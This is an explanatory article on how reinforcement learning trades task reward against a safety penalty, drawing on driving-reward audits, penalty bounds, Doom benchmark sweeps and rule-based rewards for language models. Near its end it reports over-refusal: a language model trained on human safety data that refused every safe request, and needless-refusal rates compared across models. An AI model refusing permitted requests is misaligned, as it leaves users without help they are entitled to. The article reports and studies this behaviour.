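# The exchange rate between task reward and safety cost in training

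## How a safety penalty enters training and why its scale is a free choice

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system receives a score for its actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This score, usually called the task reward, measures how well the system does the task. Many tasks also carry a danger. A car that drives fast may crash, and a chatbot that answers every question will sometimes explain how to hurt someone. Developers commonly measure harm or rule violations with a second score, the safety cost, and subtract it from the task reward. This subtraction requires an exchange rate, which is the amount of task reward that makes up for one unit of safety cost. The exchange rate determines how much harm the trained system accepts in return for performance. In practice, it often results from tuning, or from the units in which someone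 happened to record the scores.

### Policies, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains policy and reward using a thermostat. The thermostat's policy is the rule that determines whether the heater is on or off at a given temperature reading. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Before training, the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings. Over many episodes, it learns a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. In larger systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

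The return is the total reward over an episode. Designers often discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. If the same discount applies to costs, the cost of a collision a hundred steps away shrinks by the same factor, so a later harm weighs less against an immediate gain. Because outcomes are partly random, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return under the policy.

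Language models fit this scheme loosely. The episode starts with a prompt, the whole answer counts as one action, and a single reward comes at the end. Lambert notes that developers usually leave out discounting. Answer quality can't be measured directly, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. It learns from human or AI judgments about which of two answers is better.

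### The weighted sum

With both scores in hand, the simplest objective is

J(π) = R(π) − λ · C(π)

where π is the policy, R its expected return in task reward, C its expected total safety cost, and λ a fixed number, the penalty weight. One extra unit of cost lowers J by λ, and it takes λ units of task reward to bring J back to where it was. The penalty weight is therefore the exchange rate, in whatever units the two scores happen to have.

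A scalarization is any rule that turns several scores into the one number that training maximizes. Every system with a single-number reward uses one. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that such a system must be maximizing either just one of its competing objectives or a scalarized combination of them. A developer who leaves safety out of the reward is still choosing an exchange rate of zero.

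The same form appears in language-model training. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training on helpfulness comparisons and safety labels together. It defines an answer's reward as its helpfulness score minus a constant penalty weight times a label, which is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can learn either a fast policy that delivers 30 parcels a day with 2 collisions or a careful one that delivers 20 with none. Each parcel earns 1 point, and each collision adds 1 unit of cost, which is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the score. The fast policy scores 30 − 2λ and the careful one scores 20, so they tie at λ = 5, or five parcels per collision. The fast policy scores higher when λ is below 5, and the careful one does when λ is above it.

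Now a colleague rescores each parcel as 10 points, perhaps to match a convention elsewhere in the code, and leaves the penalty weight alone.

| Points per parcel | Penalty weight | Fast policy | Careful policy | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 | tie |
| 1 | 6 | 30 − 12 = 18 | 20 | careful |
| 10 | 5 | 300 − 10 = 290 | 200 | fast |
| 10 | 6 | 300 − 12 = 288 | 200 | fast |
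| 10 | 50 | 300 − 100 = 200 | 200 | tie |

The streets and parcels are the same, but with a weight of 5, the penalty for a collision now equals the reward for half a delivery instead of five deliveries. The break-even weight has moved to 50.

The fast policy does better on deliveries and the careful one does better on collisions. If the robot can learn nothing better, neither policy can improve on one count without getting worse on the other. Outcomes with that property make up the Pareto front. A policy with 18 parcels and 1 collision lies off the front because the careful policy does better on both counts, so no positive exchange rate would select it. Knowing what the robot can do is therefore enough to reject this third policy, but not to choose between the first two.

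Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment close to the rescoring one in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. Their program chose among three actions, each with a separate reward for each of two objectives. It chose a different action under each of three weightings (0.5/0.5, 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9), as intended. The researchers then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 and kept the weights. The program now chose the first objective's best action both under equal weights and under the weights meant to favor the second objective. In a larger test, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When the researchers made the energy penalty ten times larger, policies trained on a weighted sum no longer reached high task reward, even though the team tried a wide range of weights. The energy penalty is not a safety penalty, but it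 enters the weighted sum in the same way. The researchers attribute the difficulty to differing units, since a vacuuming robot's task score may be in square feet cleaned and its penalties in kilowatt-hours and newtons, which leaves its designers to find the weights by trial and error.

### What preferences can and cannot fix

One might hope that decision theory supplies the missing unit. Its main result on measuring value is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which concerns a person's preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

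- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, or holds them equal.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet all four behave as if the person were maximizing the expected value of some number attached to each outcome, the utility.

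Continuity makes it possible to measure preferences numerically by comparing options with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The preferences fix the scale only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

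A second traveler may have exactly the same preferences over the same gambles as the first, yet the three cities might range from torment to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Nobody could detect this difference from their choices, so adding the two travelers' utilities requires a further assumption about how the units compare.

The same is true of separately built scores for deliveries and collisions. If the task reward is multiplied by a and the safety cost by c, the penalty weight must change from λ to λ · a / c to preserve the ranking of policies. For the robot, a is 10 and c is 1, so the weight rises from 5 to 50. Adding a constant to every policy's total reward or cost doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts all policies equally. The multipliers can change the ranking, and neither scale determines what they should be.

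This result is narrower than it may sound. Someone who ranks whole outcomes, counting parcels and collisions together, has one utility function. That function contains an exchange rate, which reflects whether the person prefers 30 parcels with 2 collisions to 20 parcels with none. The rate is left undetermined because designers usually build the two scores separately and then combine them without asking anyone which outcome they prefer.

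Continuity implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people deny that any chance of death is worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) makes the objection precise by defining an outcome as infinitely bad if a gamble with any chance of it ranks below every safe gamble. If the better of two safe options is mixed with an infinitely bad outcome, the mixture beats the worse option when the chance of disaster is zero and loses to it when the chance is any higher. The two are never equal, so continuity fails and no single-number reward can express the preference. For the robot, no finite λ would be large enough. The street-crossing reply also has force here, because a robot that leaves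 the depot runs some risk of a collision, and a designer who really held collisions to be infinitely bad would keep it parked.

Some researchers also doubt completeness. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) showed that the kind of reward reinforcement learning normally uses, computed from the system's most immediate experience, requires the four axioms and another about timing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that writing down such a reward commits the designer to all five, and so rules out goals whose values have no common measure. The weighted sum compares injuries with deliveries even if the designer believes they are incomparable.

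### Learned scores have the same gap

Reward models might seem to escape the problem, because nobody picks their units by hand. Most of them rest on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Training adjusts the network until its score differences fit the raters' choices, so the unit of score measures how consistently raters choose. Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either option. A difference of about 2.2 means that they choose i nine times in ten, and a difference of about 4.6 means that they choose it ninety-nine times in a hundred.

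How consistently raters prefer one answer to another is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every rater picks the better answer in both pairs, so both improvements earn the same score difference. The problem is worse in real datasets, which typically contain only one comparison per pair and so don't show how often raters prefer one answer to the other.

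Whitfill and Slocum also tried to measure the stakes directly. Five labelers went through more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to turn the worse answer into the better one. In one pair, the worse reply to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, both replies were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement was valued at 0.13. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison somewhat favors the first model, since it was trained on the quantity being tested, but the result suggests that choices carry limited information about importance. Using money also solves only part of the unit problem. The labelers didn't actually pay, and the researchers divided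 each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that the strength of people's concern varies by the same amount for everyone.

The zero point is also a free choice. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, restates the standard observation that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) proves a stronger result for reward models, that adding a different constant for each prompt changes neither the training loss nor the ranking of answers to any prompt. Comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better. The constants cancel when the weighted sum is used to compare answers to the same prompt, but they do affect rules that refer to an absolute level, such as a limit on cost. Training on numerical ratings instead of comparisons ties the level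 of the scores to the raters' own averages.

The Bradley-Terry unit lets us translate the penalty weight of Nguyen and colleagues into rater preferences. With a weight of 3, an unsafe answer still beats a safe one if more than about 95 percent of raters would find it more helpful. If 90 percent would, the helpfulness gap is 2.2 and the safe answer wins, but at 99 percent the gap is 4.6 and the unsafe answer wins. The cost measure is cruder still, since every unsafe answer is labeled 1, whether the harm is an insult or a death. A weight above the largest helpfulness gap would put the safe answer ahead in every such pair, but Nguyen and colleagues found that very large weights make training numerically unstable. They get the same effect by swapping the labels in the data so that the safe answer counts as the preferred one.

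The number 5 in the robot's objective is arbitrary because it depends on the scale used for the scores. Rescaling the scores and adjusting the weight to match leaves the rate of five parcels per collision unchanged, and that rate determines whether the robot hits something twice a day. Training applies such a rate even when nobody has examined it. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27 percent of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start, so the run had traded some prompts against others without data on which mattered more.

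## Working out the accepted crash risk from a driving reward

Anyone with a complete reward function can work out its exchange rate, even if its designers never chose one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details, because only one of the ten had thoroughly described its reward, discount, time step and the conditions that end an episode. They could calculate the exchange rate for nine of the ten reward functions. The tenth was for a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible.

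### A crash compared with a parked car

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rather the car stayed parked, so the parked car should get the higher total reward. But under seven of the nine reward functions, the car that crashed got the higher total.

CIRL, a 2018 system trained in the CARLA driving simulator, is an example. The car earned its speed in kilometers per hour as reward every tenth of a second, and lost 100 points a single time if it hit a vehicle or pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it earned those points back in less than a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues calculated that on a 1 km route, a parked car would score 0 and a car that crashed would score 16,900, even after losing another 1,000 points for a second spent in the oncoming lane.

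The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA used a reward of 1 point per meter of progress. Its penalty for total collision damage was 0.00002 points, equal to the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimeter. The drive with the crash scored 501 points, and the parked car scored 0. One of the seven failures is less serious because the task was a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

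### From a break-even point to kilometers per collision

The second test adds a trip that reaches its destination and asks how often the car must succeed before driving scores as well as staying parked. By the continuity axiom, such a break-even probability exists whenever the parked car ranks between the crash and the success. Knox and colleagues call it the indifference point, p. If G is the total reward of a trip, then

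G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

which rearranges to

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Suppose a successful trip scores 1, parking scores 0 and a crash scores −9. Then p is 9/10, and driving outscores parking once more than 90 percent of trips succeed. To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

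The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half of the route the car covers before crashing. At a 90 percent success rate, the car completes nine trips per crash, so on a 1 km route it drives 9.5 km per crash.

With success at 1 and parking at 0, the size of the crash penalty equals the number of successful trips that make up for one crash, so a designer can calculate the penalty from a safety target. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates ranging from one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. If trips are 10 km long, driving would break even with parking at the US rate if the crash penalty were about 80,000 times the reward for a successful trip, and at the San Francisco rate if it were about 2,500 times the reward.

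Only two of the surveyed reward functions passed the first test. One, from 2018, gave 1 point for crossing an intersection and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. The other, from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at v meters per second.

| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Break-even success rate | Km per collision |
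|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, 1 km | 0 | −9 | 1 | 90% | 9.5 |
| Intersection, 20 m | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 83.5% | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive, 40 m | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 | 96.2% | 1.02 |
| CARLA, 1 km | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none | none |
| CIRL, 1 km | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | none | none |

The last two rows have no break-even point because driving earns more reward than parking even if every trip ends in a crash. For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues report a crash total of −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value needed to produce their published break-even rate.

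LeTS-Drive's crash penalty runs to thousands of points, yet its reward still favors driving over staying parked when the car crashes once in every 26 trips. This is because a parked car loses a point per second, or 120 points by the 120-second time limit, while a successful trip loses only 31. With a 60-second limit, driving would break even with parking at a success rate of 98.8 percent, or 3.2 km per collision. Knox and colleagues suspect that most such time limits exist only to keep training manageable, but this one also helps set the accepted crash risk.

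### The comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues looked for a rough range of risk that American society tolerates. The United States prohibits drunk driving but lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive, although they crash more often per kilometer than any other age group. To estimate the crash rate of drunk drivers that age, the researchers multiplied the group's rate by 37, a published estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more.

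None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. LeTS-Drive's, the strictest, would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager. Its figure is 1.02 km per collision, which implies very roughly 2,000 km per collision for the teenager.

The human figures are crude. Police reports leave out many minor crashes, and the American and San Francisco rates above differ by a factor of 32. But only a far larger error would change the result. Comparing crashes by distance is also a problem because the two rewards that passed the first test cover 20 or 40 meters of difficult driving, while human averages include long stretches of empty highway. Counting trips instead of kilometers avoids this, but the rewards still break even at one crash in 26 trips and one in 6.

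The calculation also adds up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the teams discounted during training. This doesn't affect the LeTS-Drive result, because that team didn't discount. For the intersection reward, applying the team's discount factor of 0.99 at every time step raises the distance from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km.

### Trial and error, and the car that never moves

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues that they had started with a weighted sum, watched what the system learned, and changed the weights or terms until it drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects in other settings. This tuning also means that the crash penalty partly reflects how well an unfinished policy drove when someone adjusted the penalty.

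A practical argument for keeping the crash penalty low is that an agent facing a high one may learn to stay parked before it learns to drive. Suppose success scores 1, a crash −999 and staying parked 0. Driving then has a positive average score only above 99.9 percent success, and a beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −499. *DriveMind* (2025) describes similar behavior. Agents with no reward for progress ended up at nearly zero speed, and another agent, trained with large safety penalties, was often overly cautious. The first result supports the argument only weakly, because parking is the best policy when progress isn't rewarded. The second fits the argument better.

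Cars can also learn to stay still for reasons unrelated to the crash penalty. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained an older driving system called Roach with four times as much data in each update. On many routes it learned not to drive, because standing still in the right position already earned much of the available reward.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers should separate the true reward from shaping, which is extra reward meant to help the system learn. The crash penalty could start low and rise as the policy improves. If a successful trip has a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.5 makes driving worthwhile for a car that succeeds half the time. Once the car succeeds on 95 percent of trips, driving is still worthwhile with a penalty of 9. When the penalty reaches its true value, no shaping remains, and the final policy is subject to the full penalty. Starting with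 a good policy could serve the same purpose as starting with a low penalty.

The reply is sound in principle, since how well a beginner drives has no bearing on how bad a crash is, but Knox and colleagues left testing it to future work. The last increases in the penalty would also be demanding. With a penalty of 80,000, driving would be worthwhile only if the car crashed less than once in 80,000 trips, and checking this takes an enormous amount of driving. Simulators can now supply that much driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, 2025) reports training a system called GIGAFLOW on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, after which it averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

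### Driving rewards since the survey

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards were still plain sums, and that many of the others used hand-tuned weights. The only validation method they found was a set of checks by Knox and colleagues, which they considered hard to apply by hand, giving the example of searching for behavior that a reward encourages by accident. The break-even calculation is much easier because it needs only three totals.

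Some newer rewards are more carefully built but still lenient by this measure. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) put their reward terms on a common scale, ranked them by priority and added a penalty for driving dangerously close to others. Collision rates fell by 21 percent on average compared with baseline rewards. The reward for arriving is at most 1, and the crash penalty runs from 0.5 to 1 depending on speed. If parking scores 0, the break-even success rate on these two terms alone is between a third and a half. The team tuned the overall scale of both terms by experiment, but it cancels out of the calculation. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terms alone,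 the break-even success rate is 29 percent if every failure is a crash with a vehicle and 37.5 percent if every failure is a crash with a pedestrian or cyclist.

A reward with a lenient crash penalty doesn't necessarily produce cars that crash often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crashing or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise, so driving breaks even with staying parked at a 50 percent crash risk. Yet their trained cars caused collisions in only 2.1 percent of tests among recorded human traffic. The rate fell to 0.7 percent when training also penalized departures from a model of 30 minutes of human driving. The break-even point only compares driving with parking. A car that arrives safely still scores higher than one that crashes, so training keeps reducing crashes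 wherever that requires little sacrifice. The exchange rate matters most when safety requires giving something up. For example, cars trained without the human data sometimes squeezed through narrow gaps where cars trained with it waited.

Jaeger and colleagues reduced the explicit crash penalty further, to almost nothing. Their car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, with deductions for lapses such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point, a penalty they kept small so that a car early in training wouldn't be punished for setting off. A crash halfway therefore scores about 49 points, while staying parked scores 0, so the reward fails the first test. Even so, in CARLA the car hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did, though it had trained on 30 times as much data.

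The main penalty for a crash is losing the points for the rest of the route. The car loses 91 points if it crashes after a tenth of the route but only 11 after nine-tenths, although the victim's injuries are the same. This weakness appeared in a second simulator, nuPlan, where the car could finish its route before the 15-second scene ended and then had no route points left to lose. Jaeger and colleagues found that their cars drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions, and added a constant bonus for surviving each moment.

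*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) closes part of this gap. If the car collides or goes more than half a meter off the road, its total reward for that 3.2-second stretch becomes −5, regardless of the progress it made. Reward from earlier stretches still counts.

Another approach varies the exchange rate during training instead of fixing it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW in giving each simulated car a random crash weight between 0 and 1 and supplying that weight to the policy as an input. A single network thus learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly, and the operator picks the weight after training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that designers then have to search over the distribution of weights instead of shaping the reward.

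For testing, Sisask and colleagues set the crash weight to its maximum of 1, the most cautious setting. A crash at 36 km/h then subtracts 2 points, as many as the car earns by reaching all eight waypoints on a full route. If we ignore the smaller terms and any reward after the route ends, such a crash halfway scores −1 and a completed route scores 2. The car therefore averages zero if it completes one trip in three and crashes halfway on the others.

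## Choosing a fixed penalty weight

Most of the driving teams found their penalties by trial and error. A designer can also calculate a penalty from the size of the rewards, compare several weights in separate training runs, or fit the weights to ranked examples.

### A penalty that outweighs any reward

If a designer wants a system never to take an unsafe action, whatever the task reward, the penalty must exceed the most that an unsafe action could earn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large that penalty must be.

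Thomas and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The designer lists the states that count as violations, such as hitting someone. Other states are irrecoverable, such as when the car hasn't hit anyone yet but is too close and too fast to stop. An action is unsafe if it leads to either kind of state. They assume that a violation follows an unsafe action within H steps, which for the car is roughly the time it needs to stop. After a violation, the system receives a reward of −C at every step forever.

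Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest task rewards per step, and γ the discount factor. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then pays C forever, for a total of

(r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H) / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the system can avoid violations forever, so the action is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action always scores higher if

r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H < r_min

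which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 per step if H is 10, and about 1.73 if H is 100. The penalty recurs forever from the violation onward, so its total discounted value at the moment of the violation is about 11 points for the shorter horizon and 173 for the longer one, compared with 100 for a perfect run. The longer horizon needs a larger penalty because the system collects more reward before the violation, and because discounting shrinks a later penalty more.

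The required penalty also depends on the zero point of the reward, because the penalty replaces all later rewards. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead, C would have to exceed 1.11 at the 10-step horizon. With a smaller penalty, the agent could lose less by committing a violation than by continuing to collect negative rewards.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same outcome. In these systems, some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid every avoidable failure. Any larger penalty also works, although designers often can't calculate the minimum. This result is consistent with the earlier point that no finite weight can express an infinitely bad outcome, because that point concerned gambles, and deterministic systems involve no tradeoff between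 a reward and a tiny chance of disaster.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, using a 10-step horizon and updating C as new rewards came in. The method matched or outperformed several other safety methods, with a fraction of the violations. Some violations still occurred during training because the bound describes the best policy, not one still learning. Setting C higher by hand reduced violations further but slowed progress on the task.

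### When every action carries some risk

On a real road, even a careful driver may crash. Suppose a cautious action leads to a crash 1 percent of the time, and a bold one earns an extra point but leads to a crash 2 percent of the time. The two actions have the same average score when the penalty for a crash is 100 points. If the bold action's risk is only 1.1 percent, that penalty rises to 1,000 points. The closer the two risks are, the larger the penalty must be for the cautious action to score higher, so no single penalty ranks the less risky action first in every possible case.

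Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to systems with random outcomes, which they didn't test. They count an action as safe if the system can then keep the probability of a violation below a threshold p. They assume that any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty C divides by q · γ^H − p. This is negative because q can't exceed p, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive C meets the resulting condition. A large penalty might still work in a particular environment, but it can't be derived from this argument.

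Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take chance into account by asking how much a system's choices affect its risk. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimize the probability of an unsafe ending. In their formula, the reward for an unsafe ending is

min(r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D / K)

D is the longest average episode length across all starting points and all policies that eventually finish. K, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of a safe ending. They put it at 1 for deterministic tasks, and it approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. If rewards run from −0.1 to 1 and D is 50 steps, the reward for an unsafe ending is −55 when K is 1 and −550 when K is 0.1.

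The formula is better read as giving a large enough penalty than as giving the exact minimum. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy, but in their four-state example, a smaller penalty that left out D still produced safe policies in some cases.

Calculating D and K would require knowing how every policy performs, so the program estimates the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest returns it has predicted so far. Accidents lower its predictions, which widens the gap and raises the penalty. In a small grid world containing lava, the researchers also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder navigation task, where any collision ended the episode, the method failed far less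 often, but earned less reward, than two methods that trained under an explicit cost limit of zero.

This penalty implies an extreme exchange rate, since any reduction in risk is worth any loss of reward. The method also treats all unsafe endings as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, but someone would then have to choose the scaling factors.

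### Comparing several weights

A designer who can't calculate a weight can run a sweep, training once with each of several weights and comparing the results. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) did this in *HASARD* for six tasks built on the video game Doom. They multiplied the safety cost by 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 before subtracting it from the reward. Each cell below gives the task reward, then the unweighted cost.

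| Task and source of cost | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons; overloading | 16.40 / 9.09 | 3.86 / 1.64 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Gather items; standing on lava | 128.61 / 92.23 | 42.30 / 19.13 | 25.93 / 6.00 | 17.64 / 2.12 |
| Collect health items; picking up poison | 94.94 / 50.49 | 57.04 / 23.06 | 18.30 / 6.03 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Shoot enemies; harming bystanders | 109.61 / 41.34 | 86.67 / 33.23 | 64.79 / 24.60 | 30.41 / 8.55 |
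| Descend a cave; fall damage | 609.65 / 408.35 | 441.61 / 399.14 | 196.93 / 2.29 | 203.46 / 1.20 |
| Detonate barrels; harming bystanders or itself | 35.27 / 13.25 | 27.93 / 10.28 | 18.39 / 6.37 | 0.57 / 0.20 |

The same weight had very different effects across tasks. Raising it from 0.1 to 2 left the shooting agent with 28 percent of its reward and the health-item agent with none. The effect could also be abrupt within a task. In the cave, doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut fall damage from 399 to 2 and more than halved the reward. A weight tuned on one task is therefore a poor guide to another, and a sweep over widely spaced weights can miss the point where behavior changes.

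The sweep's figures are best compared only with each other. At a weight of 1, the reward for weapon delivery is 0.13 in the sweep but 5.47 in the benchmark's main results, and Tomilin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The zeros in the last column could mean that doing nothing is the best policy at a weight of 2, or that training failed to find a better one. The main results suggest that training failed on the health-item task. A method that adjusts its weight during training reached a reward of 38.19 with a cost of 4.90 on that task. That policy would score about 28 at a weight of 2, while the agent trained with that weight scored about zero.

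As with cars that learn to stay parked, the penalty probably discouraged the agent before it could learn to tell the items apart. The task starts with 30 health vials worth 1 point each and 40 harmful items that add 1 unit of cost each. Leaving aside the larger health packs, an agent that picks up items at random averages +0.37 points per item at a weight of 0.1 and −0.71 at a weight of 2. At the higher weight, it first learns to pick up nothing, and then it no longer gets the experience it needs to distinguish vials from harmful items. Tomilin and colleagues saw similar behavior when they made violations end the episode or wipe out progress. In the health-item task, agents trained with the cost term earned 0.01, while agents that ignored cost earned 18.09.

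Large weights also make the training signal noisier, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. Suppose a crash subtracts 1,000 points and happens once in 1,000 episodes. Crashes then lower the average score by 1 point, but individual scores have a standard deviation of about 32. Measuring the average to within about 0.1 points would take around 100,000 episodes. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones are equally good in theory.

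Sweeps are also common in language-model training. For example, the Safe RLHF paper compared seven fixed weights. A sweep shows what each weight produces, but someone still has to decide which result is acceptable.

### Fitting weights to ranked answers

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to name a weight. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used such rankings to calculate the weights. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of safety features:

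total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each feature φ is a probability estimated by a language model grader. Some features concern a single property, such as whether an answer apologizes, judges the user or contains disallowed content. Others place the whole answer in one of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The sum had 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy.

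The researchers had a model write four answers of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and written rules determined the ranking. They then chose the weights that minimized the average of this loss over all ranked pairs:

max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a 5 and a polite refusal a 2. The safety terms must then favor the refusal by at least 4 points, 3 to close the gap and 1 for the margin. If someone multiplied the helpfulness scores by ten and fitted the weights again, the safety terms would have to favor the refusal by at least 31 points. So refitting largely solves the units problem that the delivery robot's fixed weight had.

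Like other comparisons, these rankings don't show how much worse one answer is than another, so the fitted weights depend on how much higher the helpfulness model scored the bad answers than the good ones in the examples. An unsafe answer with a larger helpfulness lead than any in the examples could still get the higher combined reward. On held-out examples, the combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 0.3 to 1.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the type of response. With the smallest grader, the error rate was 5 to 33 percent.

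Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One trained only on helpfulness data, another also used safety rankings by human annotators, and the third used the fitted rules. Human reviewers found these rates:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

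The researchers favored the fitted rules because they had the highest F1 score, a kind of average of the two columns. But when the two columns are nearly equal, F1 implies an exchange rate of about one to one, so a percentage point of unsafe answers lowers the score about as much as a point of needless refusals. The fitted rules had a needless refusal rate 12.3 points lower than the human-data model's and an unsafe answer rate 2.7 points higher. If both rates apply to equal numbers of requests, the human-data model is better for anyone who thinks an unsafe answer is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

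The human-data model also shows how a rate can arise by accident. Its first version refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in its training data had an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before making the comparison above.

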